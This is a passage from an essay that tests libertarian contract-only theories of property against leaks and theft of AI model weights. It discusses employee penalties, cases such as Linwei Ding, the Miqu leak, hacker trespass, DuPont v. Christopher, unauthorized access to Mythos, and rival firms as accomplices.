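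In 2001, Kinsella gave the example of an employee who knows the secret formula of a soft drink and moves to a competitor. He wrote that an injunction and damages against the employee are "clearly" proper, because the employee is violating his contract.

This is hard to reconcile with the 2003 paper, where Kinsella says that a contract creates no enforceable obligation to do anything. He points out that courts rarely force people to do what they promised. If a singer refuses to sing at a wedding, a court will order her to pay damages, partly because she might sing badly if forced. When courts do order performance, as in the sale of a particular painting or piece of land, they are transferring property, as his theory requires, whereas an order to keep a secret transfers nothing to the developer.

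Kinsella could say that silence is different from singing because nobody has to supervise its quality. That gives courts a good practical reason to treat them differently, but it doesn't identify any property that the employee transferred. Rothbard also objects to orders that only forbid things. In the Mises Daily chapter, he discusses an engineer who agrees to work for the oil company ARAMCO for five years and leaves early. Courts won't make him go back, but they will forbid him to work for a similar company until the five years are up, which Rothbard calls "one step removed" from compulsory slavery. Forbidding someone to disclose one file is a much smaller burden than keeping him out of his profession, but Rothbard's objection doesn't depend on the size of the burden. He thinks people can't transfer control over their own will, so a promise about how they will use it gives nobody an enforceable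 right.

Rothbard has another basis for an injunction. He could say, as in his example of Brown and Green, that the employee owns the secret only conditionally and that disclosing it is theft. Kinsella can't use this argument, because he denies that anyone owns the secret.

Kinsella could instead rely on property in physical things. If the weights are on the developer's own drive, a court can order the employee to return the drive. The developer could also ask her for a limited right over her computers. Kinsella accepts covenants over houses, and an employee could similarly agree that nobody may store the developer's weights on any computer she owns. The agreement could include computers she buys later, just as Jones can agree to transfer $1,100 he doesn't have yet. If she then put the weights on her laptop, she would violate a property right she had given the developer, and a court could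 order her to delete the file.

Such a clause would be of little use for a soft-drink formula, which a leaker could recite over the phone. It works better for weights, because she needs a machine to move them, but it would not cover a friend's computer or one she rented. So the title-transfer theory supports payment and orders about particular machines and drives, but not the general secrecy order that Kinsella endorsed in 2001.

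### A penalty she cannot pay

Suppose a leak would cost a developer $4 billion in future profits. An employee has agreed to pay $100 million if she discloses the weights, but she owns only $2 million in assets. After a leak, the developer can collect that $2 million, which is 2% of the penalty and 0.05% of the loss. Rothbard notes that people in medieval and early modern Europe often agreed to pay twice what they owed if they defaulted. If the employee had likewise agreed to pay twice the loss, or $8 billion, the developer would still collect $2 million.

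Rothbard calls failure to pay on a performance bond implicit theft, but that description fits the employee badly. If Jones has the money, he is keeping $1,100 that belongs to Smith, whereas the employee never had the other $98 million to keep. The developer might claim part of her future earnings if the agreement covered them, but she would have to earn a great deal for that to matter.

The penalty may also fail to deter her. Suppose a buyer offers her $20 million for the weights. If she refuses, she keeps her $2 million. If she sells, she has $22 million, but the developer takes all of it if it catches her. If the chance that she is caught is p, her expected wealth after selling is (1 − p) × $22 million, which is more than $2 million whenever p is below about 91%. If she cares only about money and is willing to gamble, no penalty in the contract, however large, will deter her when p is below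 that level.

The developer can improve its position by holding money in advance. Suppose it also pays $10 million into an account that she can't touch for several years and forfeits if she leaks. She now has $12 million if she stays honest, $32 million if she sells the weights undetected and nothing if the developer catches her. Selling earns her more on average only if p is below 62.5%. The arrangement fits the title-transfer theory well, since the money exists and both sides have agreed who gets it. Rothbard similarly thinks an employer that pays someone $1 million in advance for lifelong service can demand it back with interest if he leaves.

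None of this would deter an employee who leaks out of conviction, or one who expects a foreign government to look after her. Kinsella says the threat of losing property and reputation seems to be enough to make contracts useful. That is plausible for someone who hopes to keep working in the industry, but less so for someone who can retire on the proceeds of one sale.

It also matters whether the contract names a sum. If it doesn't, Rothbard would leave the developer with very little. In his theatre example, when the actor doesn't show up, the owners can't recover what they spent on publicity unless he agreed in advance to pay. Kinsella's view is more favorable to the developer because he accepts both damages for broken agreements and tacit agreements. An employee who knows that courts award damages for leaks has arguably agreed to pay them. But a tacit agreement to pay an unknown sum, possibly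 in the billions, is a weak basis for taking everything she owns.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The Ding case gives some idea of the penalties courts impose on insiders. According to Reuters, prosecutors said Ding took information about the hardware and software Google uses to train large models, including chip blueprints. As far as the charges show, he didn't take model weights. He joined Google in 2019 and began copying files three years later, when a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him.

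Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, the engineer began in May 2022 and over the next year copied more than 500 confidential files to his own account on Google Cloud. They say he downloaded the material to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before he left Google, and that by then he had founded a company in China, Zhisuan, that proposed to train large AI models.

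In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google engineer on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge upheld only the trade secret counts.

On 1 September, Judge Vince Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

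An earlier Google insider, Anthony Levandowski, pleaded guilty to one count of stealing trade secrets about self-driving cars. The US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail* puts his restitution at about $756,000. That is a small sum for a company of Google's size, but it doesn't show what a court would award for a leak of frontier weights. Ding's lawyers argued that Google had suffered no actual loss and that he should pay no restitution, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). A developer whose weights had been posted on a public website would have much stronger evidence of loss.

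An agreed penalty would avoid that argument, because the developer wouldn't have to prove a loss. Rothbard, drawing on the historian A. W. B. Simpson, says creditors hardly ever sued for damages when penalty bonds were common, because the contract had already fixed the sum. The bonds disappeared after English courts stopped enforcing them in the seventeenth century and gave creditors only the original debt, interest and reasonable damages. Rothbard thinks the courts were wrong, because their job was to enforce transfers of property, not to work out fair compensation.

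But a penalty for disclosure might not have applied to Ding, because prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the alleged secrets to anybody, according to The Wire China. To claim payment from him, Google would then have needed a contract clause that covered copying, or would have had to rely on its ownership of the computers he copied from. A claim based on the computers could justify more than payment, since Kinsella thinks that someone who uses another person's property without consent may be liable to punishment. On the contract-only account, any case for imprisoning Ding has to rest on what he did with Google's machines, because the secrets weren't property that he could steal.

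### The customer's employee who leaked Miqu

In January 2024 an anonymous user posted the weights of a language model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a Mistral model. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. He described it as an old model that Mistral had trained from Meta's openly available Llama 2 so that it could start working with a few customers quickly. The leaked copy had a watermark, a hidden mark to help identify it, and was quantised, meaning that it stored the weights at lower precision to save space. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster might consider crediting Mistral, and other users made their own versions of the model.

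Mistral hasn't published its contract with the customer, so it isn't clear what the employee had agreed to. Suppose he had signed a secrecy agreement with his employer but nothing with Mistral. On the contract-only account, he owes his employer whatever that agreement provides. If the employer agreed to pay Mistral for any leak by its staff, Mistral can collect from the employer, which can then try to recover the money from him. But Mistral has no contractual claim of its own against him.

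The employee knew the model was Mistral's, but knowing about a contract doesn't make someone a party to it. He also didn't necessarily misuse anything that Mistral owned. If the file was on his employer's computer, he used that computer without his employer's consent.

A developer can close this gap fairly easily by requiring everyone with access to sign an agreement with it directly, or the customer can add a clause to its employment contracts transferring a leaker's money to the developer. Rothbard's theory allows such a clause because people can transfer their money to whomever they like. The customer's promise to pay may still be worth more than either, since a company usually has more money than any of its employees. That promise also gives the company a reason to limit how many employees can reach the file.

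### Broad clauses and things people remember

A secrecy clause can be too vague to enforce. In the *Reply to Van Dun*, Kinsella says that an owner who attaches a condition to a transfer must communicate it, and that the other party must be able to identify it. "If I give anyone a copy of the weights of an unreleased model, I owe $100,000" meets this requirement. "If I reveal anything sensitive, I owe $100,000" probably doesn't, because the employee can't tell which disclosures would require her to pay. If neither she nor the developer could have identified those disclosures when she signed, the developer could hardly say that she had agreed to pay for them.

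Some clauses are clear but cover too much. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit papers threatened departing employees with the loss of equity they had already earned unless they agreed not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. Ordinary courts can refuse to enforce a clause because it is unreasonable or against the public interest, but Rothbard's theory has no such test. He says the penalty can be any amount the parties agree on, and he criticises the courts that first relieved debtors in cases of hardship. An employee who had freely signed such a clause at the start of her job would therefore have less protection under his theory than under present law. She might have a better complaint if the employer added the condition after she had earned the equity, because the employer would then be threatening to take something she already owned.

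Employees also take away what they have learned. According to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, AI companies are increasingly suing competitors and former employees over trade secrets, partly because competition for engineers is fierce. An engineer who has spent three years training models knows which methods work and which ones wasted months. She can't leave that knowledge behind, and on Rothbard's view no court may stop her using it in a new job. She could still agree to pay if she used a particular method elsewhere, but both sides would need to be able to distinguish that method from her general skill, including what she knew before she was hired.

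Ding's lawyers used this difficulty in his defence, telling the jury that the notes he copied were personal ones meant to help him retain knowledge of his work at Google, The Wire China reports. The jury convicted him anyway. The defence would have been much less plausible if he had taken weights. An engineer may remember how she trained a model, but she can't remember its weights, so if those exact weights turn up at her new employer, somebody copied a file. A clause that covers only weight files would protect the developer's most valuable secret without restricting how former employees use their own experience.

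### Leaks that expose wrongdoing

Suppose an engineer finds that her company is defrauding its customers by telling them it deletes their data while secretly training on it. She has agreed to pay $100 million if she reveals anything about how the company trains its models. Does she owe the money if she tells the customers?

Taken literally, the title-transfer theory suggests that she does, because she agreed to a clear condition and it has been met. A libertarian might add that she has no duty to report other people's wrongs, so in agreeing to stay silent she agreed only to something she was already free to do.

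But the company is using this agreement to keep money it got by deception. On Kinsella's account of fraud, a seller who knows that the buyer's conditions haven't been met doesn't gain ownership of the payment, so the customers may still own what they paid. Kinsella also holds a getaway driver responsible for a bank robbery. If the engineer can't sell the company her services as a getaway driver, it is hard to see how she could sell it her help in concealing a fraud. A defender of the contract-only account should therefore say that the company can't collect a penalty from someone for exposing its rights violations. Rothbard's statement of the theory doesn't include this limit, but the limit fits his view that contracts exist to protect property.

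The case is harder if the company hasn't violated anybody's rights. For example, an employee may think the public should know that a model the company is about to release did badly in safety tests. Her agreement may then be valid. On the promise theory, she may be right to speak out and still owe the company compensation. She can also reveal the test results on the title-transfer theory, and she owes nothing more once she has paid the agreed sum. This is an attractive feature of the theory, but few people could afford to speak out if that sum were $100 million.

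Someone who wants to show that a developer misused its customers' data or ignored a danger needs to reveal documents, not weights. Internal messages would be enough to show the misuse, and test reports would show that the developer had ignored the danger. Her reason for breaking her agreement with the developer covers only what she has to disclose to expose the wrong. If she also posts the weights, the developer keeps its full claim against her for that.

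Occasionally the weights themselves may be evidence of wrongdoing. Suppose a developer trained its model to put hidden security flaws in code it writes for certain customers. The company could dismiss leaked documents as forgeries, but outsiders could test the model. Even then, an employee could ask a regulator to examine the model on the company's servers, or give a copy in confidence to officials who can keep it secure. Since 2016, US trade secret law has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. It doesn't give the same protection to someone who posts the secret on a public website.

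An employee or customer might be justified in publishing the weights if officials refused to act, the harm was grave and nothing less would convince anyone. They would have to be very sure of their judgement because a leak, unlike a mistaken accusation, can't be corrected afterwards.

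## Hackers and others who take weights without having promised anything

A hacker who has never dealt with a developer can't have broken a promise to it. On the contract-only account, any claim the developer has against him must therefore rest on its ownership of physical property. That ownership makes it wrong for him to break into its servers, but it is harder to show that he owes anything for the weights, since the account denies that anyone owned them.

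### Using a computer without its owner's consent

Kinsella (2010) sets out his view of computer trespass in *Why Spam is Trespass*, a collection of blog posts from 2004 to 2006. He argues that the owner of a computer has the right to keep other people from using it, and that sending an email uses the recipient's computer because the message causes physical changes in it. He compares this to knocking on a door. A neighbour may knock to borrow a cup of sugar because householders normally allow it, but a "no trespassing" sign withdraws that permission, and the permission doesn't extend to selling cookies at four in the morning.

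Trespass can also be committed remotely. Kinsella's example is Zotob, a self-spreading program that infected computers running Windows 2000 in August 2005. A hacker who makes a developer's server send him a file is using that server, much as a burglar in the building would. He is still trespassing if he logs in with a stolen password, just as a burglar is if he enters with a stolen key.

Kinsella's principle is stricter than the traditional American law of trespass to goods. Open Casebook's *Trespass to Chattels* reproduces a ruling that states the traditional rule, under which someone who meddles with another person's goods is liable if, for example, he damages their condition, quality or value, or deprives the holder of their use for a substantial time. Copying a file may do neither. Some courts have found liability anyway because of a small burden on the machine, as when eBay won a case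 against a company whose automated programs were collecting its auction data. Mossoff complained that judges had to resort to fictions to find that spam had "dispossessed" anyone of a computer network.

A libertarian can object to hacking without the fiction, because the hacker uses someone else's computer without consent. If a stranger sleeps in Ann's car overnight, he has used it without her consent even if he leaves it spotless. The United States also has a statute against unauthorised access to computers, so a hacker who damages nothing can still break the law.

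If a cloud company owns the servers, whether a hacker trespasses against the developer depends on what the developer rented. A tenant can complain about a burglar even though the landlord owns the house, because the tenant has paid for the right to exclude people for a time. A developer that rents particular machines for its sole use is in the same position. If it has only paid the cloud company to run its model on whatever machines are available, the hacker trespasses against the cloud company alone.

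### Jed's oil

In his 2001 paper, Kinsella tells the story of a farmer, Jed, who discovers oil under his land. Nobody else nearby knows about it, so Jed plans to buy his neighbours' land cheaply. One neighbour, Cooter, wonders why Jed is so cheerful, sneaks onto his land at night and finds out. The next morning Cooter tells everyone at the barbershop. One of them phones a nephew at the *Wall Street Journal*, and soon the neighbours are asking for far more than Jed had hoped to pay.

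Kinsella grants that Cooter is liable for the trespass "and harms flowing therefrom". But he says the neighbours may act on what they have heard, because the land is theirs and nobody may force them to sell it at the price they would have accepted without that information.

Kinsella uses the story against Rothbard's reserved-rights theory. Cooter had no title to the knowledge, so on that theory he couldn't pass any on, and the neighbours would have to pretend they had never heard of the oil. Kinsella adds that geologists would have to leave it off their maps. This last claim goes too far, because Rothbard allows independent discovery, and geologists who found the oil themselves could map it. The objection does hold for the neighbours, who learned about the oil through Cooter.

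The hacker is in Cooter's position, and it is not obvious how much Cooter owes. Suppose Jed had hoped to buy ten farms for $100,000 each and they now cost $1 million each. Cooter has trampled some grass and cost Jed $9 million. If a geologist had told the neighbours, Jed would have lost the same $9 million and had no complaint against anyone. On Kinsella's view, nobody has a right to the market value even of their own property, and Jed didn't own the farms whose price went up, so it is unclear why Cooter should owe more than the cost of the grass. Kinsella accepts that he does without explaining why, then moves on to the neighbours.

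The gap is wider for weights. Copying the file might use $50 of the developer's server time, while the leak costs the developer $4 billion in future profits. A supporter of the contract-only account could say that the hacker must pay for the harm his break-in caused, must hand over whatever he gained, or may not use information he got by violating somebody's rights.

### Paying for the harm

If a vandal slashes a taxi's tyres, the driver may lose a day's fares. The driver had no right to those fares, since passengers were free to take the bus, but most people would make the vandal pay for them as well as for the tyres. The vandal violated the driver's right to his tyres, and the lost fares are part of the harm this did. Kinsella can therefore consistently say both that nobody has a right to the value of a secret and that Cooter must pay for Jed's loss.

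But the taxi driver lost money because he couldn't use his taxi, whereas the developer's servers still work. An intruder doesn't owe compensation for every loss that his break-in leads to. Suppose a man breaks into a restaurant to get out of the rain, notices through the window how many people walk past at midnight, and opens a late-night café next door. The restaurant loses customers because he broke in, but he hardly owes it compensation for them.

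The cases differ in what the owners were using their property for. The developer was using its servers partly to keep the weights secret, and the hacker spoiled that use even though the machines still run. Jed likewise relied on his right to exclude people from his land to keep the oil secret. The restaurant wasn't using its walls to hide the crowd outside. This distinction is probably the best defence of Kinsella's concession, because it connects the loss to something the developer owns. It gives the developer no claim against a rival that trains an equally good model, just as Jed has none against the geologist.

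Compensation for harm still leaves gaps. If the hacker keeps the file and never opens it, the developer has lost very little so far and can collect very little. If the hacker posts it for free, the developer may lose billions, which the hacker can't repay. Most of that loss would result from the choices of people who download the file. Kinsella doesn't seem to think this excuses the trespasser, since Jed's loss resulted from his neighbours' lawful bargaining.

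### Giving up the gains

Suppose Ben takes Ann's van one night without asking, earns $500 delivering furniture and returns it undamaged. Ann has lost nothing, but many people would say that Ben shouldn't keep all the money. A rule that wrongdoers must give up their gains would also apply to a hacker who runs stolen weights privately and would never have paid for access.

It is unclear how much of the gain should go to the developer. Ben earned his $500 partly by carrying furniture, so he might owe Ann only a fair rent for the van, perhaps $80. By the same reasoning, a hacker who sells the weights to a rival for $20 million would owe the developer $50 for the use of its server. To claim the rest, the developer would have to argue that the hacker should have paid for the weights too, but on the contract-only account nobody owned them. If Ben had driven the van to a riverbank and picked up a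 gold nugget that belonged to no one, Ann would have a stronger claim to rent for the van than to the nugget.

Kinsella's rule that a sword belongs to whoever owned the metal doesn't help the developer much either. The developer would own any copy that the hacker saved on one of the developer's drives, but the hacker would own the copy on his own disk.

A libertarian might insist that nobody should profit from a trespass. That would be a reason to take the $20 million from the hacker, but giving it to the developer would need a further reason.

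### Losing the freedom to use the information

In his 2001 paper, Kinsella says that owners may use their property as they like unless they have agreed not to or have acquired the information "by a violation of the information-holder's rights". The second exception bears directly on deletion, because the hacker acquired the weights in this way and so may not run them, even on his own computer.

Kinsella doesn't argue for the exception, and it fits poorly with the rest of his view. The break-in was wrong, but if nobody owns information and the disk belongs to the hacker, it is hard to see how running the model afterward could violate anyone's rights.

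The exception makes more sense as a way of undoing the trespass. Suppose a burglar photographs Ann's private letters with his own camera. The camera and film are his, yet Ann can surely demand that he destroy the pictures. Destroying them puts him and Ann back where they were before the break-in, and he loses only what he got by trespassing. This is fair even if nobody owns the words in the letters. For the same reason, the developer can demand that the hacker delete the weights, even before he has used them.

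Weights are easier to give up than most secrets, because a hacker can delete the file completely and remember none of it. A court can't make Cooter forget about the oil, though if he had told nobody and quietly bought a neighbour's farm, it could make him offer the farm to Jed at the price he paid.

One difficulty is that Kinsella's wording requires a violation of the information-holder's own rights. If the hacker trespassed only against a cloud company, the violated right belonged to that company, even though the information was the developer's. The cloud company could then demand deletion, but the developer would need a contract obliging it to do so.

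The contract-only account can support an order to delete the hacker's copies and a claim for the harm he caused, without treating the weights as property. It has much more trouble justifying a claim to his profits. The order and the claim for harm both depend on a trespass, so neither is available against someone who learns a secret without trespassing.

### Photographs of an unfinished plant

On 19 March 1969, two local photographers, Rolfe and Gary Christopher, flew over a plant that the chemical company DuPont was building in Beaumont, Texas, and took sixteen photographs for a client they refused to name. DuPont said it had developed a secret process for making methanol that gave it an advantage over other producers. Parts of the process were visible from directly above during construction, and a skilled person could have worked out the rest from the photographs.

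DuPont sued for damages and asked the court to stop the photographs from circulating. The Christophers replied that they had stayed in public airspace, broken no aviation rule, betrayed no confidence and deceived nobody. Their argument is very close to the contract-only account.

A federal appeals court rejected the defence in 1970 and let DuPont's case go ahead. According to the opinion, published by the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, Texas law forbade discovering a trade secret by any "improper means", not only by trespass or breach of confidence. A competitor could take apart the finished product or do its own research, but it couldn't take the process without permission while DuPont was making reasonable efforts to hide it. The judges said it made no difference whether the flight was legal. They were also concerned about the cost to companies of guarding against such spying.

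The court relied on the *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of American law by legal scholars. Under the *Restatement*, someone who breaks into an office to steal a formula commits two wrongs: breaking in and getting a secret by improper means. On the contract-only account, only the break-in is a wrong. Nobody broke in at Beaumont, so anyone who thinks the Christophers wronged DuPont has to accept that getting a secret by improper means is also a wrong.

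A libertarian can say that they behaved badly without wronging DuPont, and part of the court's reasoning is open to this reply. The judges said it was improper to learn a process without spending the time and money to discover it independently, unless its holder had disclosed it or been careless. But someone who takes apart a finished product may also avoid most of the cost of research, and the judges did not object to that. They objected to the deviousness of the method and appealed to "commercial morality" to explain why it was wrong.

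A reader of Kinsella's posts on spam raised a more troubling case in a 2015 comment. A neighbour stands in the public road with an X-ray camera, photographs an invention inside somebody's garage and publishes the pictures. Kinsella could perhaps call this a trespass because the X-rays enter the garage, whereas the Christophers' camera only caught light that had already left DuPont's land. But both victims would say that somebody spied on them, and it is hard to believe that the direction of the rays gives the inventor a complaint and DuPont none.

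This counts against the contract-only account as a full explanation of what is wrong with spying. Its supporters can fairly answer that physical boundaries are at least easy to check, while the court admitted that "improper" would always be "a word of many nuances". They may think it better to let a few spies go unpunished than to let judges decide which ways of looking are too devious.

The gap matters less for weights than for chemical plants, because weights can't be read from an aeroplane and copying a weight file nearly always means using a machine or drive that belongs to somebody else. There may have been a trespass even in computer cases where courts followed the DuPont ruling. Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* describes *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a competitor's bots collected tens of millions of quotes from a public insurance website. The court drew on the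 DuPont case to explain how a method could be improper although each quote was free. If the website's owner had refused the bots permission, Kinsella could object to them on the same ground as eBay did.

### The users who guessed where Mythos was

In April 2026, a small group of outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview but did not get a copy of its weights. The group, which used a private Discord chat, reportedly got in on the day Anthropic announced the model. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that they guessed the model's location, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had earlier taken from another company. One member worked for a contractor to Anthropic. According to the report, the group kept using the model, but not for cyberattacks. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained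 access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* notes that Anthropic said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

Kinsella (2021), in *Nobody Owns Bitcoin*, imagines a digital currency in which anyone who enters the correct secret key can transfer a coin. If a stranger guesses the key and spends the coin, Kinsella tells the loser, in effect, "too bad", because he doesn't think anyone can own such coins. Other libertarians disagree. *Yes, You Should Own Bitcoin* (2026) argues that people can clash over the use of bitcoin and so need property rights in it. That argument wouldn't extend to weights, because copying them, unlike spending a coin, leaves the original holder with them.

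Courts in several common law countries have recognised digital assets as property, but Liu points out in *Interference Torts in the Digital Asset World* that the traditional claims for taking or interfering with goods don't yet cover them.

The Mythos users can't rely on Kinsella's argument about the coin, because they used someone else's computers. Finding out where a house is doesn't give anyone permission to go inside. Anthropic had announced that only selected organisations could use the model, which served as a "no trespassing" sign. It also doesn't matter much that the group benefited from an earlier theft of information. If Jed's neighbours may act on what Cooter told them, the group could perhaps use what it had learned to work out the address, but not to use the machines it found there.

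It is less clear whom they wronged. They reportedly got in through a vendor's systems, so they may have trespassed against the vendor, or against whoever had the right to exclude people from those machines. The member with the contracting job may also have broken a promise. If so, Anthropic or the vendor could have a claim against that person like the one a developer has against an employee.

It is easier to work out what the group owes than what a hacker owes for weights. A chip processing one person's query can't process another's at the same moment, so the group used up something people can come into conflict over. If it used $5,000 worth of computing time, the owner of that time can ask for $5,000 without anyone having to decide whether information is property.

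Permission to use a machine can also have limits. In a post for the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law, the law professor Camilla Hrdy discusses a lawsuit in which OpenEvidence, which runs a medical chatbot, alleged in February 2025 that a competitor had used carefully written prompts to extract its trade secrets. Hrdy asks whether courts will compare this to taking apart a product bought in a shop, or to hacking and the flight over DuPont's plant. On the contract-only account, the comparison with the shop fails because a buyer can do what he likes with a product he owns, but the chatbot's users don't own the machines it runs on. OpenEvidence let the public ask two questions a week and gave licensed medical professionals unlimited use. Someone who lied about having a licence would be using the machines without real consent, whatever the questions were about.

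The account helps a developer least when the developer leaves a secret in the open by mistake. Quiroz-Gutierrez recalls that Fortune first learned of Mythos because a security lapse had exposed details of it in a publicly accessible database. People who put pages on the public internet normally invite others to read them, so a journalist who read those details was hardly trespassing. If a developer accidentally put its weights there, a visitor who took them for an intentional release would have its implied permission to download them. But a visitor who realised it was a mistake would be more like someone who finds a stranger's front door open and knows the owner wouldn't want him inside.

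## Rivals who obtain weights they know were stolen

A rival company that buys leaked weights may not have signed an agreement with the developer or broken into its systems, but it is probably the party the developer would most like to sue. A large competitor could perhaps cover a $4 billion loss, while an employee with $2 million could not. In the 1980s a Texas court ordered the oil company Texaco to pay Pennzoil $10.5 billion for luring Getty Oil away from its deal with Pennzoil, and an appeals court later reduced the award by only $2 billion.

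Under the contract-only account, such a rival seems not to be liable, because it never agreed to keep the secret. Kinsella suggests one way to hold the rival liable.

### The getaway driver

Kinsella gives the example of an employee who takes a soft-drink formula to a competitor. He calls an injunction against the competitor "more questionable" than one against the employee, since the competitor had no contract with the company. But he thinks a competitor that wants the secret and knows the employee is breaking his agreement may be an accomplice. He compares it to a getaway driver in a bank robbery and a mafia boss who orders a murder, who share the blame for crimes that other people carry out.

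The argument has three premises: the employee violates the company's rights by revealing the formula, people who knowingly take part in a violation are responsible for it, and a competitor takes part if it solicits the secret. Kinsella adds that the employee doesn't break his agreement until he reveals the formula to the competitor, so the competitor is involved in the breach itself and doesn't merely benefit from it afterwards.

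A libertarian can use this argument because it holds the competitor responsible for its own conduct and doesn't require anyone to own the formula. But Kinsella writes only that "it could be argued" that the competitor is an accomplice, and he would let courts stop it from using the secret "in narrowly defined cases" that he doesn't define. He also calls the employee a "trade secret thief", an odd term if nobody owned the secret.

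### Whether a broken contract can have accomplices

Breaking a contract, if it is wrong at all, is a different sort of wrong from robbery and murder, which are attacks on people and their property.

Anyone who thinks the employee wrongs the developer by breaking her promise can easily accept the argument, since paying someone to break her word is a way of taking part in the wrong. Courts have long held people liable for this. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995), a summary of American law, traces the idea to Roman law, which gave relief against anyone who induced another person's employee to reveal business secrets. In 1853 English judges held that a theatre manager could sue a rival for luring away a singer under contract.

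Some lawyers think this rule is a mistake. The law professor Russell Weintraub called it a "counterintuitive and inefficient monstrosity". *Contract Breacher as Wrongdoer* (1999) describes the puzzle that contract law leaves a person free to break a contract and pay damages, yet someone who persuades her to do so commits a tort, a civil wrong for which a court can make him pay.

Suppose a singer has agreed to perform for $10,000, and the theatre expects to make a profit of $5,000 from the evening. A second theatre offers her $20,000. If she accepts and pays the first theatre $5,000, the first is no worse off, and she has $15,000 instead of $10,000. The second theatre seems to have done nothing wrong by making a better offer.

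But this works only because the singer can pay. An employee who leaks weights could cover only a tiny part of the developer's loss, so Weintraub's objection is much weaker for weights than for singers.

Rothbard's objection holds whether or not anyone can pay. In the Mises Institute's *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, he describes a film actor who agrees to make three pictures and backs out before the studio has paid him. Rothbard says the actor has taken nothing from the studio and so owes no damages, even if the studio has spent a lot of money expecting him to turn up. According to a note, a clause promising damages would make no difference, because it would be just another promise. Rothbard was later less strict in *The Ethics of Liberty*, where he allowed performance bonds.

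Rothbard doesn't discuss a rival studio that lures the actor away, but his premises leave little doubt that the studio violates no one's rights. If the actor violates nobody's rights by leaving, the studio can't be an accomplice to a violation. Rothbard also defends boycotts, in which one person urges another not to deal with a third, on the ground that everyone involved acts voluntarily.

Unlike the actor, an employee has usually received a salary from the developer. On Rothbard's view, she might therefore owe part of it back if she leaked the weights, and keeping that part would be theft. But a rival that paid her for the weights had no part in whether she returned her salary, so it would be an accomplice to that theft only if it did something like help her hide the money.

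Kinsella faces the same difficulty, because his accomplice argument of 2001 relies on the ordinary view of contracts that he rejected two years later.

A better version of the argument leaves the contract out. A rival that pays an engineer to trespass on the developer's servers by copying the weights, or hires a hacker to do it, is much like the mafia boss. Even Rothbard could agree. A post on Econlib quotes him as saying that a boss who orders his men to rob a bank becomes a participant in the robbery. According to the post, this is hard to reconcile with his view that incitement should not be a crime, which he defended by arguing that people who act on a speech have chosen freely. The boss's men presumably chose freely too. But paying for a particular break-in is closer to giving an order than to making a speech, wherever Rothbard should have drawn the line.

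### How involved the rival has to be

The clearest case is a rival that approaches an employee and offers her $20 million for the weights before she has copied anything. The rival is an accomplice to the trespass, and also to the breach if breaches can have accomplices.

Suppose she has already copied the file when she offers to sell it to the rival. The trespass is over, so the rival can't take part in it. But she has not yet disclosed the file, and the rival would be paying her to do so. Kinsella mentions only a competitor that "actively solicits" the secret, but his point about timing also applies to one that accepts an offer. So this rival is an accomplice if breaking a secrecy agreement violates the developer's rights, but not on the title-transfer theory. If she emails the file without being asked, the rival has not taken part in the trespass or the disclosure, even if it knows exactly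 what it has received.

A rival may also hire the employee and ask no questions. Engineers often change jobs, and a firm doesn't become responsible for a leak just because it hired the person who committed it. It is different if the firm deliberately gives her a reason to bring the weights with her. Suppose it promises her a large bonus if its model matches her old employer's within a month, which she couldn't achieve honestly. Her managers would then share responsibility for the theft, even if they never asked how she did it.

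A rival that buys weights from a broker a year after an employee leaked them, knowing about the leak, is not liable as an accomplice to the copying or the first disclosure unless it ordered the weights in advance, because both were over before it became involved. A rival that regularly buys from the broker, however, may be encouraging the next leak and may share responsibility for it.

There is good reason to think that a rival doesn't wrong the company just by using weights it knows were stolen. When a newspaper publishes a company's leaked memo, its readers know that somebody probably broke a promise, but it would be absurd to say that each of them wrongs the company by reading the memo or acting on it. In the story of Jed's oil, some of the neighbours may well have guessed that Cooter had been trespassing, but Kinsella lets them all use what Cooter told them.

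Limiting the rule to people who make money from the secret would not help a defender of the developer. Profit would then be what makes the use wrong, and on the contract-only account it is not wrong to profit from information that nobody owns. Supporters of the account should admit that, on their view, the patient rival does nothing wrong. This is uncomfortable because that rival may gain as much as the one that commissioned the leak, and may harm the developer as much. Supporters can reply that people are generally responsible for what they do, not for how much they gain from what others do.

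### xAI's suit against OpenAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI in the United States in September 2025. According to North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2026), it claimed that former employees had taken source code and other confidential information when they left for OpenAI. The dispute was about code and training methods, not weights, and the outcome depended on how much a company has to do before it is liable for secrets that recruits bring with them.

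Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secrets suit against OpenAI on 24 February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that xAI had instead pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time. In March she refused to pause the case for six months while xAI investigated further.

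xAI's new complaint concentrated on Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its Grok 4 model, and on a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Li never worked at OpenAI, which withdrew its offer, according to Belanger (2026), in *Musk has no proof OpenAI stole xAI trade secrets, judge rules*. xAI argued that OpenAI had induced Li to reveal its secrets by asking him to present a past project.

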